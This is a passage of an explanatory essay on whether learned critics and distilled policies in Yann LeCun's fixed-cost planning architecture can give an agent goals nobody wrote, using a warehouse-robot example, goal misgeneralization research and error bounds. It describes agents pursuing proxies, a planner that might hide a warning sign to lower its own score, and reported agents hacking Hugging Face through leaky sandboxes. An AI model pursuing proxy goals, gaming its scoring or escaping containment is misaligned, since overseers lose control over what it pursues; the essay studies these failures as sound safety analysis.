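# Learned critics and distilled policies in planning agents: do they bring learned values back?

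## An agent that plans against a fixed cost

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts where different courses of action would lead and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost function is a rule that gives every situation a number, with higher numbers for worse situations. Control engineers have run machines this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control, typically with a hand-written cost and hand-written predictive equations. Some newer proposals for general-purpose AI keep the hand-written cost but make the predictions with a neural network, which learns from data how the world behaves.

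Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, made the best-known of these proposals in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design centres on a fixed cost, a function that training cannot alter. This is attractive for safety because designers can read, debate and edit a hand-written function, which nobody can do with goals spread across the billions of trained numbers (the weights) in a large network.

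The agent still contains two trained parts that shape its behaviour. One is a critic, a network that predicts how much fixed cost will follow from a given state. The other is a distilled policy, a fast network that learns to output the planner's actions without planning. Either might come to steer the agent toward something other than a low fixed cost, which would again give it goals that nobody wrote down.

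### The six modules

LeCun calls the work a position paper. He claims no priority for its ideas but offers a way to fit them together. The agent has six modules. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model, a trained network, fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It is the most complex module, and because the world is never fully predictable, LeCun wants it to produce several plausible futures. The cost module converts any state, observed or imagined, into a single number, which he calls energy and explains as the agent's level of discomfort. A short-term memory stores states with their costs. The actor proposes actions.

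The sixth module, the configurator, adapts the other modules to the current task. It primes perception to pick out the relevant part of the scene, sets up the world model for the situation, and adjusts the weight the cost module gives each source of discomfort.

All of these modules are differentiable, so one can calculate how a slight change in a module's input would change its output. This calculation runs through the whole chain, from an action to the predicted state to the cost of that state. An actor can use it to find small adjustments to a plan that would lower the cost, without trying them in the real world.

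### Planning mode and reactive mode

Take a robot that carries boxes through a warehouse and has just reached a junction between two aisles. In planning mode (LeCun's Mode-2, by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow, deliberate "System 2") the episode starts with perception, which produces an estimate s[0] of the current state, and the cost module records how bad that state is. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], and so on up to a[T]: roll forward, turn left, roll forward again. The world model simulates the result one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next:

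s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Now the cost module scores the imagined trip by adding up the cost of the predicted states:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and simulation and scoring start over. Where cost varies smoothly with the actions, the actor can follow the gradient. Where cost jumps, or where the robot has only a few discrete moves, the actor can use another search method, such as dynamic programming or a pruned search tree. When the sequence stops improving, the robot carries out only the first action, or the first few, and plans again from its new sensor readings. Finally, the memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic later trains on.

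The planner's horizon is the number of steps it simulates. A collision within the horizon appears in the simulation, but later events can affect the planner's choice only through the critic's forecast.

Reactive mode (Mode-1) has far fewer steps. Perception estimates the state, the policy A maps that estimate straight to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), and the robot executes it. LeCun states that this process uses neither the world model nor the cost. Both may still run in the background without affecting the current action. The cost module computes the cost of the current state and stores it in memory, and the world model can predict one step ahead and then be corrected against the next observation. Any influence the fixed cost has on a reactive move comes from the earlier training that produced the policy.

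The agent includes such a mode because planning takes a lot of computation and uses the agent's only world model, which can serve one task at a time. Several policies, by contrast, can run side by side, each for its own set of tasks. LeCun therefore has the agent first solve a task by planning and then train a policy to reproduce the planner's answers, so that a practised skill no longer needs careful planning. The policy can also draft an initial plan for the planner to improve.

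### What the cost module holds fixed

The cost module itself has a fixed half and a trained half. In LeCun's notation, with s for a state:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is the fixed cost, and the trainable cost (TC) is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of terms, and each term gives the agent one drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests fixed terms for external force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals, excessive power use and low energy reserves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a plain-language account of the design, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

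For the warehouse robot three terms will do:

IC(s) = u₁ · collision(s) + u₂ · low battery(s) + u₃ · wet floor(s)

Suppose that, after weighting, a collision adds 100 points to the fixed cost, each metre on wet floor adds 5, and each minute with a nearly empty battery adds 1. The configurator sets the delivery as a sub-goal. When two routes deliver the box equally well, the agent chooses between them based on these three terms and whatever the critic adds.

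LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or outside modification, because the agent might otherwise suffer "behavioral collapse" or drift towards bad behaviour. If training could change the wet-floor term, for example, the robot could lower its cost either by staying on dry floor or by changing the term until wet floor no longer added to the cost, and the second is often easier.

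Less of the agent is immutable than the word might suggest. The functions IC₁ to ICₖ stay as written, but the configurator sets the weights u and v, so the relative weight of a collision and a flat battery can change from task to task. The fixed functions also take their input from perception or from the world model. A force sensor can report an overload more or less directly. But LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a cost for the pain of nearby humans, which no instrument measures, so that term would have to rely on a learned representation. He also says planning mode differs from classical optimal control in having a learned world model and a learned cost function, though this is true only of the total cost, C, and not of IC.

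The critic has two jobs in the design. It predicts long-term outcomes so that the agent relies less on the computationally expensive world model, and it lets the configurator give the agent a sub-goal through a learned cost. LeCun also lists ways to specify an agent's behaviour. Designers can program the behaviour explicitly, write an objective for the agent to minimize, train a policy to copy an expert's actions, or have the agent watch experts and infer what objective they seem to be pursuing. He prefers a written objective to programmed behaviour because it is simpler to engineer and more robust when conditions change. The last method gives the critic a further use, because it adds a part that represents a preference the designers intended the agent to learn from data, rather than a forecast of the fixed cost. The harder cases are those in which a critic that should only forecast the fixed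 cost ends up ranking outcomes differently than that cost does.

### The claim of safety by design

LeCun has presented this kind of architecture as a safety measure for several years. His slides for a March talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024) list "controllable & safe" systems among his aims and add "By design, not by fine-tuning." He said the same in a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and named large language models as the systems that depend on fine-tuning. According to Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he expects objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails to be safe by construction, and compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep in check.

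A company is now pursuing the idea. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and became executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris-based start-up that raised $1.03 billion in early 2026. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", but the statement includes no test of this aim. The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

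A language model's behaviour, by contrast, comes from training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Then, as LeCun explains to the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), people rate its outputs, and training adjusts its parameters so that good outputs score higher and bad ones lower. Experts may also write example answers for it to learn from. Either way, the resulting dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate function that a designer could inspect and correct. LeCun objects that this training covers the common questions but leaves a long tail of uncommon ones, on which a model that had seemed clever can produce nonsense. He is talking about wrong answers, but the same problem applies to unsafe ones, because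 a refusal learned from familiar requests may fail on an unfamiliar one.

A written guardrail can work in situations the agent has never encountered. If the world model correctly predicts that a plan ends in a collision, the collision term raises the plan's cost. This advantage holds only if somebody has written the right term, the world model predicts the collision, and the agent is planning at that moment rather than acting reactively. The cost module also adds its terms together, so a guardrail that is just one more term can be outweighed by a large enough reduction in other terms, including a reduction that the critic wrongly predicts.

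LeCun's second argument is about reliability. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI Labs, that predicting the consequences of actions is the only way to build a reliable agent. That may be true, but good prediction helps an agent reach whatever outcome its total cost ranks best, even if that ranking differs from the one the designers wrote.

His public position had not softened by the autumn of 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep an agent away from outside systems, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do." Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he dismissed an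 AI takeover as science fiction and argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

In Seoul he also said that fine-tuning can stop language models from giving dangerous answers. This is in slight tension with the podcast episode behind Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. In the episode's published description he calls such models intrinsically unsafe, and in the summary he proposes objective-driven systems with safety constraints instead. The two views are compatible if fine-tuning lowers the rate of bad answers and a built-in objective rules out bad actions. The claim about the objective is the stronger one, and it depends on the written objective actually steering the agent.

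### Two ways to miss the goal

Critics of the proposal have mostly objected to the written objective. Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, grants that the architecture may lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost module. Nobody knows how to write a function that would make a capable agent controllable. Researchers call this the problem of outer alignment, which concerns whether the fixed cost matches what the designers want. The warehouse robot has a small version of this problem. None of the three terms in its fixed cost covers the condition of the boxes, so a robot that minimized that cost perfectly might still crush the goods.

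Inner alignment is the separate question of whether what the agent pursues matches the fixed cost. Even if the designers repaired their cost function until it captured everything they care about, the agent could still act on a different ranking of outcomes, learned in training and encoded in the critic or the policy.

Such a failure usually arises through goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training signal was correct. A robot that spins in circles when the lights go out isn't an example, because it has lost its abilities and isn't pursuing any goal. That is an ordinary breakdown. If a robot faithfully learns from a badly written cost function, the training signal itself is wrong, and the failure is an outer alignment problem.

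To apply these ideas to a critic one needs a standard of comparison. The long-run fixed cost of a state is the total fixed cost that will in fact follow from it:

L(s) = IC(s[1]) + IC(s[2]) + IC(s[3]) + …

where s[1], s[2] and the rest are the states the agent will pass through after s. (In practice researchers often count distant costs for less than near ones.) A critic that reproduced L exactly would save computation and add no preferences of its own. Real critics make errors, and most errors are not values. One that overestimates every state by the same 10 points is inaccurate, yet it changes no choice between plans of equal length. What matters is the order. If state A has a lower long-run fixed cost than state B, and the critic nevertheless scores A as worse, then a planner that relies on the critic can choose B.

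A learned value is a ranking of outcomes that is stored in trained weights, steers behaviour, and differs from the ranking by long-run fixed cost. Three signs together give good evidence of one. First, the ranking departs from long-run fixed cost in a consistent direction rather than randomly. Second, the agent competently pursues what it ranks higher, steering, timing its actions and taking detours to get it. Third, the ranking persists when the designers change the fixed cost, which shows that it influences behaviour independently of the function it came from. Persistence comes in degrees, since further training may erase the ranking in an hour or barely change it.

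### Yellow signs in the warehouse

The warehouse robot can show all three signs if we add one fact about its training. Staff put out a yellow warning sign whenever a floor was wet and removed it once the floor had dried, so wet floors and yellow signs always occur together in the robot's records. The wet-floor term in the fixed cost responds to water under the wheels, not to colour. A critic, however, has to forecast from a distance what the robot will encounter, and a yellow sign is as good a clue as the water and much easier to see. The sign is a proxy, meaning a feature that occurs with cost, or with its absence, in training but may not do so later.

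Four kinds of aisle are possible, and the robot trained in only two of them.

| Aisle | In training? | Fixed cost of driving through | Forecast from water | Forecast from yellow signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign | Yes | Low | Low | Low |
| Wet, sign | Yes | High | High | High |
| Dry, sign | No | Low | Low | High |
| Wet, no sign | No | High | High | Low |

In the first two rows, both forecasts agree with the fixed cost, so no amount of data from those aisles could distinguish a critic that tracks water from one that tracks yellow signs. The forecasts differ in the last two rows. Suppose a cleaner leaves a sign behind in a dry aisle, and a pipe leaks in the next aisle, which has no sign. The fixed cost favours the dry aisle by 5 points a metre, but a critic that tracks signs favours the wet one.

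If the robot turns smoothly into the wet aisle and delivers its box by that route, its driving skills are intact but its behaviour follows the wrong ranking. The designers can then test for persistence by fitting wheels that grip on wet floor, setting the weight u₃ to zero, and watching whether the robot still detours to avoid yellow signs.

Either trained part, the critic or the policy, could produce the same habit. In planning mode, the critic would add a predicted future cost to any plan that leads past a sign. In reactive mode, the policy could map a patch of yellow in the camera image directly to a turn of the wheels, without using any cost, fixed or learned.

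## How the critic is trained and what it can learn instead of the cost

A critic's forecasts come from the agent's own records. In the procedure that LeCun describes, the fixed cost module writes a triplet into the short-term memory for each state in a planning episode. The triplet holds the time, the state and the state's fixed cost: (τ, s[τ], IC(s[τ])). To train, the critic retrieves a past state s[τ] together with the fixed cost at a later time, τ + δ. It forecasts a cost from the state alone, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error:

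loss = ||IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])||²

If the warehouse robot was at a junction at time τ and on wet floor δ steps later, the label for that junction is 5.

The best forecast under this loss is the average fixed cost that followed similar states after exactly δ steps. This average can be the same for a rare disaster and a certain small cost. If one trip in 20 down an aisle ends in a 100-point collision after δ steps, the forecast is 5, the same as for an aisle where the robot will certainly be on wet floor. LeCun notes that a more complex critic could forecast the whole distribution of future costs, which would distinguish the two aisles.

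The fixed delay causes a bigger problem. Suppose δ is 10 steps and the robot covers a metre per step. Aisle A is wet from the third metre to the fifth and dry after that. Aisle B is dry except for the tenth metre. The total cost is 15 points for aisle A and 5 for aisle B, but the critic is trained only on the tenth step, so it predicts 0 for A and 5 for B.

LeCun's suggested improvement is to forecast a discounted sum, which counts every later cost but gives distant ones less weight:

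G[τ] = IC(s[τ+1]) + γ·IC(s[τ+2]) + γ²·IC(s[τ+3]) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, aisle A scores about 11.0 and aisle B about 1.9, which ranks them correctly. Apart from the discount, G is the long-run fixed cost L. The discount introduces its own distortion, since a collision 50 steps away adds only about 0.6 points, less than one wet metre at the next step. But this preference for the near future comes from the designers' choice of γ, not from anything the critic learned from data.

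To compute G, the agent has to wait until all the costs have come in. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the critic's own forecast for everything after the next step. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the standard form for critics that predict reward. Rewritten for costs, and for a critic that scores states only, the label is:

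y[τ] = IC(s[τ+1]) + γ·TC(s[τ+1])

Only the first term comes from the fixed cost. The second usually comes from a frozen copy of the critic, so that the label doesn't change with every update. An error in one state's forecast therefore becomes part of the label for the states that lead to it. Fujimoto and colleagues show that when each update leaves a small residual error, the critic learns the true long-run sum minus the discounted sum of later residuals. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.1 points that has the same sign at every step adds up to 10 points, which equals the cost of two metres of wet floor. If the residual arises only on routes with yellow signs, it can change which route the robot takes.

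### Clues that fit the data equally well

Early in the robot's training, the critic's forecasts are poor, and any change that links a visible feature to high cost reduces the loss. Yellow signs are easier to detect than the water they accompany, so the critic may learn to link yellow to cost first. Its forecasts for wet aisles are then already right. Because the loss depends only on how accurate the forecasts are, and not on which feature they are based on, it is close to zero, and little error is left to push the critic to use the water as well.

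In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which features of a goal agents learn to favour. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted 89.7% of the preferences held out from the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still favoured features of the first goal after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

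If critics behave the same way, a robot that met yellow signs early might keep penalising them even after its training began to include stale signs. But Brown and Young measured the behaviour of policies, and a critic can rely on a different feature from the one used by the policy trained beside it, as happened in an experiment with the video game CoinRun. Language-model agents can also rely on such cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions also had a formatting cue, and when that cue appeared on a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool.

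Critics may be especially prone to picking up clues about which training level the agent is in. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose policy and critic share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, with agents that have a separate encoder for each. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, the separate critic's features carried 35% more information about the training level than the shared features did, while the separate policy's features carried 20% less.

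The researchers explain the difference with an assembly line. An inspector can accept or reject a part by looking only at that part, but to forecast the total reward, the inspector also needs to know how many parts are still to come, which varies from level to level. Recognising where it is therefore helps a critic make better forecasts. In a robot trained in ten warehouses, the critic might identify the worst one by its green shelves and add that building's typical cost to every forecast. This is harmless while all the shelves in a building are the same colour, because adding the same amount to every route doesn't change which one the robot chooses. But if a new warehouse has green shelves in only one wing, the critic steers the robot away from that wing.

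### What the agent did while gathering the data

The long-run cost of a state depends on what the agent does next, so a critic learns to predict the cost under the behavior that produced its training records. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the chess program Leela Chess Zero trains its value network on the final results of games in which a search chose every move. The network therefore predicts results for a player who searches, and a player who moves by reflex might lose from a position it rates highly. LeCun's agent can act either way, so a critic trained on careful driving in planning mode could predict too low a cost for a narrow passage that the robot later takes in reactive mode.

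An agent with settled habits can also learn to ignore facts that matter. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. After training, it always takes one path for green and another for purple, so it can tell the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal.

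Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculates how large such an error can be. An agent collects a key in a corridor and earns 1 point by opening the door at the far end. If it chooses the best move 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the square beside the door. A score based on location alone would value that square at 0.994. By Suau's figures, an agent there without the key could expect only about 0.68, because it would have to go back for the key. These are exact values for a toy problem, and Suau's experiments tested policies rather than critics, but the arithmetic holds for any critic that ignores the key.

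If the warehouse robot always recharges on its way to the east wing, every record from there begins with a full battery. The critic can then learn to predict low costs in the east wing from the appearance of the walls, without using the battery reading. Its prediction will be wrong if staff later start the robot there with a flat battery.

Records from another driver pose a further problem because that driver may have reacted to things the robot cannot detect. If human drivers avoid an aisle whenever they hear people working in it, their logs show no collisions there. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of a similar problem in 12 Atari games with part of the screen masked. A value learner that allowed for hidden causes reached 1.04 times the demonstrator's average score and clearly beat methods that did not allow for them.

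Once the critic influences planning, its errors also affect which records it gets next. A critic that overestimates the cost of signposted aisles keeps the robot out of them, so the robot never makes the dry trips that would correct the forecast. Fujimoto and colleagues consider pessimistic errors much less harmful than optimistic ones, because the agent avoids the actions involved and the error tends not to spread. But avoiding those actions can also let the error last. Garcin and colleagues found that a critic can influence data collection even if the agent never consults it to choose actions. When they gave the critic an extra training objective, the policy began to collect observations containing more of the information that objective called for.

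### Imagined states and shifting inputs

LeCun allows the memory to hold states that the world model predicted during planning as well as observed ones. This could help with stale signs. If the planner simulates a drive past a sign and the world model correctly predicts dry floor, the wet-floor term returns 0, and that value corrects the critic without the robot going there.

But the world model has learned from the same records, in which every sign stood beside water, so it may well predict water again. The wet-floor term then works as designed and returns 5 points for each imagined metre. The stored triplet doesn't record whether the state was real. An immutable cost function can therefore produce a false label, which the critic will learn.

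The memory could also produce labels that the fixed cost never computed. LeCun suggests that retrieval may interpolate between stored values. For a state halfway between a near miss with a cost of 0 and a collision with a cost of 100, the critic would get a label of 50, even if no state between them has that cost.

The critic's input can also introduce errors. That input is a list of numbers that perception computes from the camera image. If perception keeps learning, the same aisle may produce different numbers next month, while the critic's weights and the older states in memory still reflect the old ones. The formula for the fixed cost stays the same, and a collision term computed directly from a force sensor keeps its meaning, but a term computed from perception's output may not.

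The configurator can cause a similar but faster shift because it adjusts perception to each task, so the same aisle might produce different numbers during a delivery and an inspection. When the critic and policy share an encoder, training the policy also changes the critic's input. Separate encoders remove that source of drift. Garcin and colleagues also found that a network with separate encoders outperformed a shared-encoder network with four times as many parameters.

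### Critics that are meant to differ from the fixed cost

The critic described so far only forecasts the fixed cost. LeCun's design also uses it for tasks for which that cost provides no labels.

The delivery sub-goal is one case, since none of the robot's three fixed terms covers deliveries. A robot that minimised only those terms could stay beside its charger all day. To make it deliver boxes, the designers might train a critic to predict the time until the box reaches its bay, with a weight of 1 point per second. A shortcut across three wet metres that saves 10 seconds then adds 15 points for the water and removes 10 for the time saved, so the robot stays on the dry route. If the configurator doubles the critic's weight, the saving becomes 20 points and the robot drives through the water, even though the fixed cost function hasn't changed.

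Such a critic needs its own training signal. *VaDar* (2026) describes a network with a separate output for each sub-goal. Each output estimates the value of an action under that sub-goal's own reward. The outputs share most of the network, so features learned for one are available to the others. This makes learning more efficient, but it may also spread a proxy from one output to another. Once the wet-floor output has learned to detect yellow, the delivery output can use the same feature if yellow signs happened to coincide with late deliveries.

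A delivery critic meets the definition of a learned value, though the designers intended this one. It can still go wrong if the agent keeps pursuing the sub-goal after it stops being useful, or gives it too much weight.

A critic can also be inferred from watching experts, through inverse reinforcement learning. Such a critic could make up for an omission in the fixed cost. The cost has no term for crushed boxes, but experienced warehouse workers handle boxes with care, so a critic inferred from their behaviour might penalise rough handling.

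Many objectives can explain the same behaviour. Workers who walk around yellow signs may be avoiding water, obeying a site rule or keeping their shoes clean. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a classic driving example in which braking for a hazard lights an indicator on the dashboard. A system that copies the driver may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. A system that infers an objective could make a similar mistake by assigning a cost to driving on while the indicator is lit. Comparing such a critic with the fixed cost wouldn't expose the error, because the critic is supposed to add something the fixed cost lacks. The designers would have to ask the experts what they were trying to do, or watch them in situations where different objectives would lead to different behaviour.

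### Means, evidence and ends

One objection to treating proxies as a problem is that the critic is meant to forecast, and a good forecast should give good scores to things that are useful. A charger isn't valuable in itself, but a robot with a low battery should still rank a route that passes a charger above one that doesn't.

DeepMind trained the value network of AlphaZero, its self-taught game player, only on the results of games. Yet McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, could largely predict the network's output from familiar chess concepts. When they fitted its scores to the difference in piece counts, the weight of each piece moved close to its conventional value by about 128,000 training steps. Material began to matter at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The rules of chess award no points for a queen,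 but the network scored it highly because players with an extra queen tend to win. The score was a correct estimate of the queen's value as a means to winning.

A fit of this kind cannot show which feature the network uses. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method might detect something that only accompanies a concept, and that the two are hard to separate in chess because changing one feature of a position usually changes others. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a search for value-like signals in robot-control networks, contains a similar warning. The networks' features predicted success well, but random projections of the data, which involve no learning, accounted for 39% of the variation.

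Changing a state directly gives better evidence. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent earns a point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks. One of the last tasks is to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond, and added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe separately. In 95.6% of these states, the critic's score was highest when both were present. The critic also usually valued nearby water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health. It had learned when a pickaxe or water is useful, and gave lower scores when they could not help.

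The same critic also used the agent's inventory as a proxy for the points remaining. Its input did not show which tasks the agent had already completed, but a full inventory usually meant that most of the points were gone. The researchers swapped inventories between early and late moments of 10,000 episodes. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's score at both moments. The lower score is sensible as a forecast for ordinary play, where a full inventory is evidence that points are gone. But it does not reflect the effect of giving an agent tools, which uses up none of its remaining points and should make some of them easier to reach.

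One can put the difference between a correctly valued means and a proxy in a formula. For any feature f, compare how much it changes the forecast with how much it changes the long-run fixed cost:

M(f) = [TC(s with f) − TC(s without f)] − [L(s with f) − L(s without f)]

Suppose being near a charger lowers the true cost by 20 points for a robot with a low battery and by nothing for a robot with a full one. A critic that lowers its forecast by the same amounts has M = 0 in both cases and values the charger purely as a means. If the critic instead lowers its forecast by 20 points in both cases, M is −20 for the full battery, and the robot will cross up to four wet metres to be near a charger it doesn't need, seeking it for its own sake. For a yellow sign in a dry ten-metre aisle, the forecast rises by 50 and the true cost by 0, so M is 50. A planner looking for a low score might even learn to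 knock the sign out of view, which would lower the forecast without lowering the true cost.

The critic should be judged against the information available to it. From a junction, the robot may be unable to detect whether an aisle is wet, and if most signs stand beside water, a penalty for the sign is a reasonable forecast. The penalty becomes a mistake if it remains when the state already shows that the floor is dry. A single case doesn't establish a learned value, because M has to differ from zero in the same direction across many states and the agent has to act on the difference.

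Strange behaviour alone is weak evidence of a learned value, because the reward itself may favour that behaviour. In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, the Crafter agent ended the game by walking into lava. The reward had no penalty for dying in lava but deducted 0.1 points for each unit of health lost, which the agent could at best regain later, at a discount. An agent with few points left to earn therefore scored better by ending the game, so much of the fault lay in the reward. When Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for death, the behaviour stopped and the agent mined more diamonds. The critic may still have contributed, since 64% of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava, and a critic score that falls as the inventory fills would make the agent undervalue the rest of the game.

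The tests with altered states cover only one agent's critic. That agent was trained with PPO, which uses the critic to train the policy but not to choose actions when the agent runs. In LeCun's planner, the critic's output is part of every plan's score, so a wrong value for a sign or charger can directly affect the next move.

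## How much of a plan's score is learned

How far a wrong forecast can change the robot's route depends on how the critic enters the plan's score. Most planners that have a critic use it once per plan, at the last simulated state. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give the score for an agent that maximises reward. For an agent that minimises cost over a horizon of H steps, it becomes:

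F = IC(s[1]) + γ·IC(s[2]) + … + γ^(H−1)·IC(s[H]) + γ^H·TC(s[H])

The fixed cost function computes the first H terms. The critic supplies the last one, which stands in for everything after the horizon.

Suppose the robot pays the same cost c at every step forever. The discounted costs sum to c/(1−γ), and the part after a horizon of H steps is γ^H of that total. With γ = 0.99, an accurate critic supplies 90% of the score at H = 10, 61% at H = 50 and 13% at H = 200. The planner would have to simulate 459 steps to bring the critic's share below 1%. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the share at H = 10 to 35%, but only because the agent gives less weight to the future.

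The critic's influence on the choice of plan depends on how much its forecasts differ between plans, not on its share of each score. If every plan ends in a state with the same forecast, the critic can supply 90% of each score without affecting the choice. When the simulated costs are nearly equal, even a small share from the critic can determine which plan is chosen.

### When a wrong forecast changes the choice

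Suppose the warehouse robot is low on battery and has two plans. Within the horizon, plan A takes three minutes and plan B takes five, with a penalty of 1 point a minute. Beyond the horizon, plan A enters an aisle with six metres of wet floor and no warning sign, while plan B enters one with two metres of wet floor and a sign. The penalties below for the part beyond the horizon are already discounted.

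| Plan | Cost within horizon | True later cost | Critic's forecast | True total | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 | 12 | 33 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 |

The planner picks A, although B's actual cost is less than half of A's. It would also have picked A without a critic, since 3 is less than 5. The critic's estimate was supposed to account for the water further on, but it left out most of it.

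For a general rule, let D be the amount by which B truly beats A, and let e be the critic's forecast minus the true later cost, before discounting. The planner wrongly prefers A when:

γ^H·(e_B − e_A) > D

In the example, the discounted errors are −18 for A and +4 for B. The difference of 22 is larger than B's true lead of 18. Equal errors would have cancelled out. If no error is larger than ε in either direction before discounting, the critic can reverse the order of two plans only when their true costs differ by less than 2γ^H·ε.

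This explains a result that Bertsekas (2024) reports in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* for problems with a finite number of states and actions. If the world model is exact and γ is below 1, a long enough horizon makes the planner choose optimally, however bad the critic is. Such a problem has a smallest gap between the value of a best action and that of the next best one, and the planner chooses optimally once 2γ^H·ε falls below that gap. For a gap of 1 point, a largest error of 20 points and γ = 0.99, this first happens at a horizon of 368 steps.

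### The most that the errors can cost

The robot plans again after every step, so it can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. To bound the total harm from these mistakes, let ε be the critic's largest error in estimating the lowest long-run fixed cost that any behaviour could achieve from a state. We assume for now that the world model is exact.

Start with a planner that looks one step ahead. It scores each possible next state by its fixed cost plus γ times the critic's forecast, so each score is wrong by at most γε. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2γε. Every later decision can lose the same amount again, discounted by its distance in time:

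2γε + γ·2γε + γ²·2γε + … = 2γε/(1−γ)

Sikchi and colleagues credit this one-step bound to Singh and Yee, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) uses it too.

To extend it to H steps, Bertsekas treats a long search as a one-step search with a better critic. This better critic plans the remaining H−1 steps itself and only then consults the trained one. Because the world model is exact, those H−1 costs are correct, and the trained critic's error enters multiplied by γ^(H−1). *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) relies on the same fact. Replacing ε with γ^(H−1)·ε in the one-step bound gives:

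loss ≤ 2γ^H·ε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 1 point, the limit is 181 points at H = 10, 121 at H = 50 and 27 at H = 200. These are totals over the agent's whole discounted future.

Actual losses are usually much smaller than this limit, because reaching it would take full-size errors in opposite directions at every decision. With an error of 5 points and a ten-step horizon, the formula gives a maximum loss of 904 points, but a robot that drove on wet floor forever would lose only 500 points for doing so. Bertsekas also shows that in a standard class of control problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the critic's error when that error is small, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

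Replanning at every step raises the limit. Sikchi and colleagues have 1 − γ^H in the denominator instead of 1 − γ. Their version fits an agent that completes each plan before making another, and at H = 50 it lowers the limit from 121 points to about 3. An agent that replans constantly can drop a half-finished plan whenever a new end state with too high a predicted value comes within reach, so it can take the early losses of many plans without completing any. But a warehouse robot can hardly carry out 50 steps without checking for people in the aisle, so the higher limit applies to it.

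The limit also rises if the agent keeps retraining its critic on the planner's results and each round adds a new error of up to ε. A formula in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a long-run limit of 306 points for H = 50, provided the search makes no errors.

### A critic at every step

Unlike the usual formula, LeCun's sums C(s[t]) over all the simulated states, where C includes both the fixed cost and the critic. Read literally, this formula adds a new forecast from the critic at every step, without a discount.

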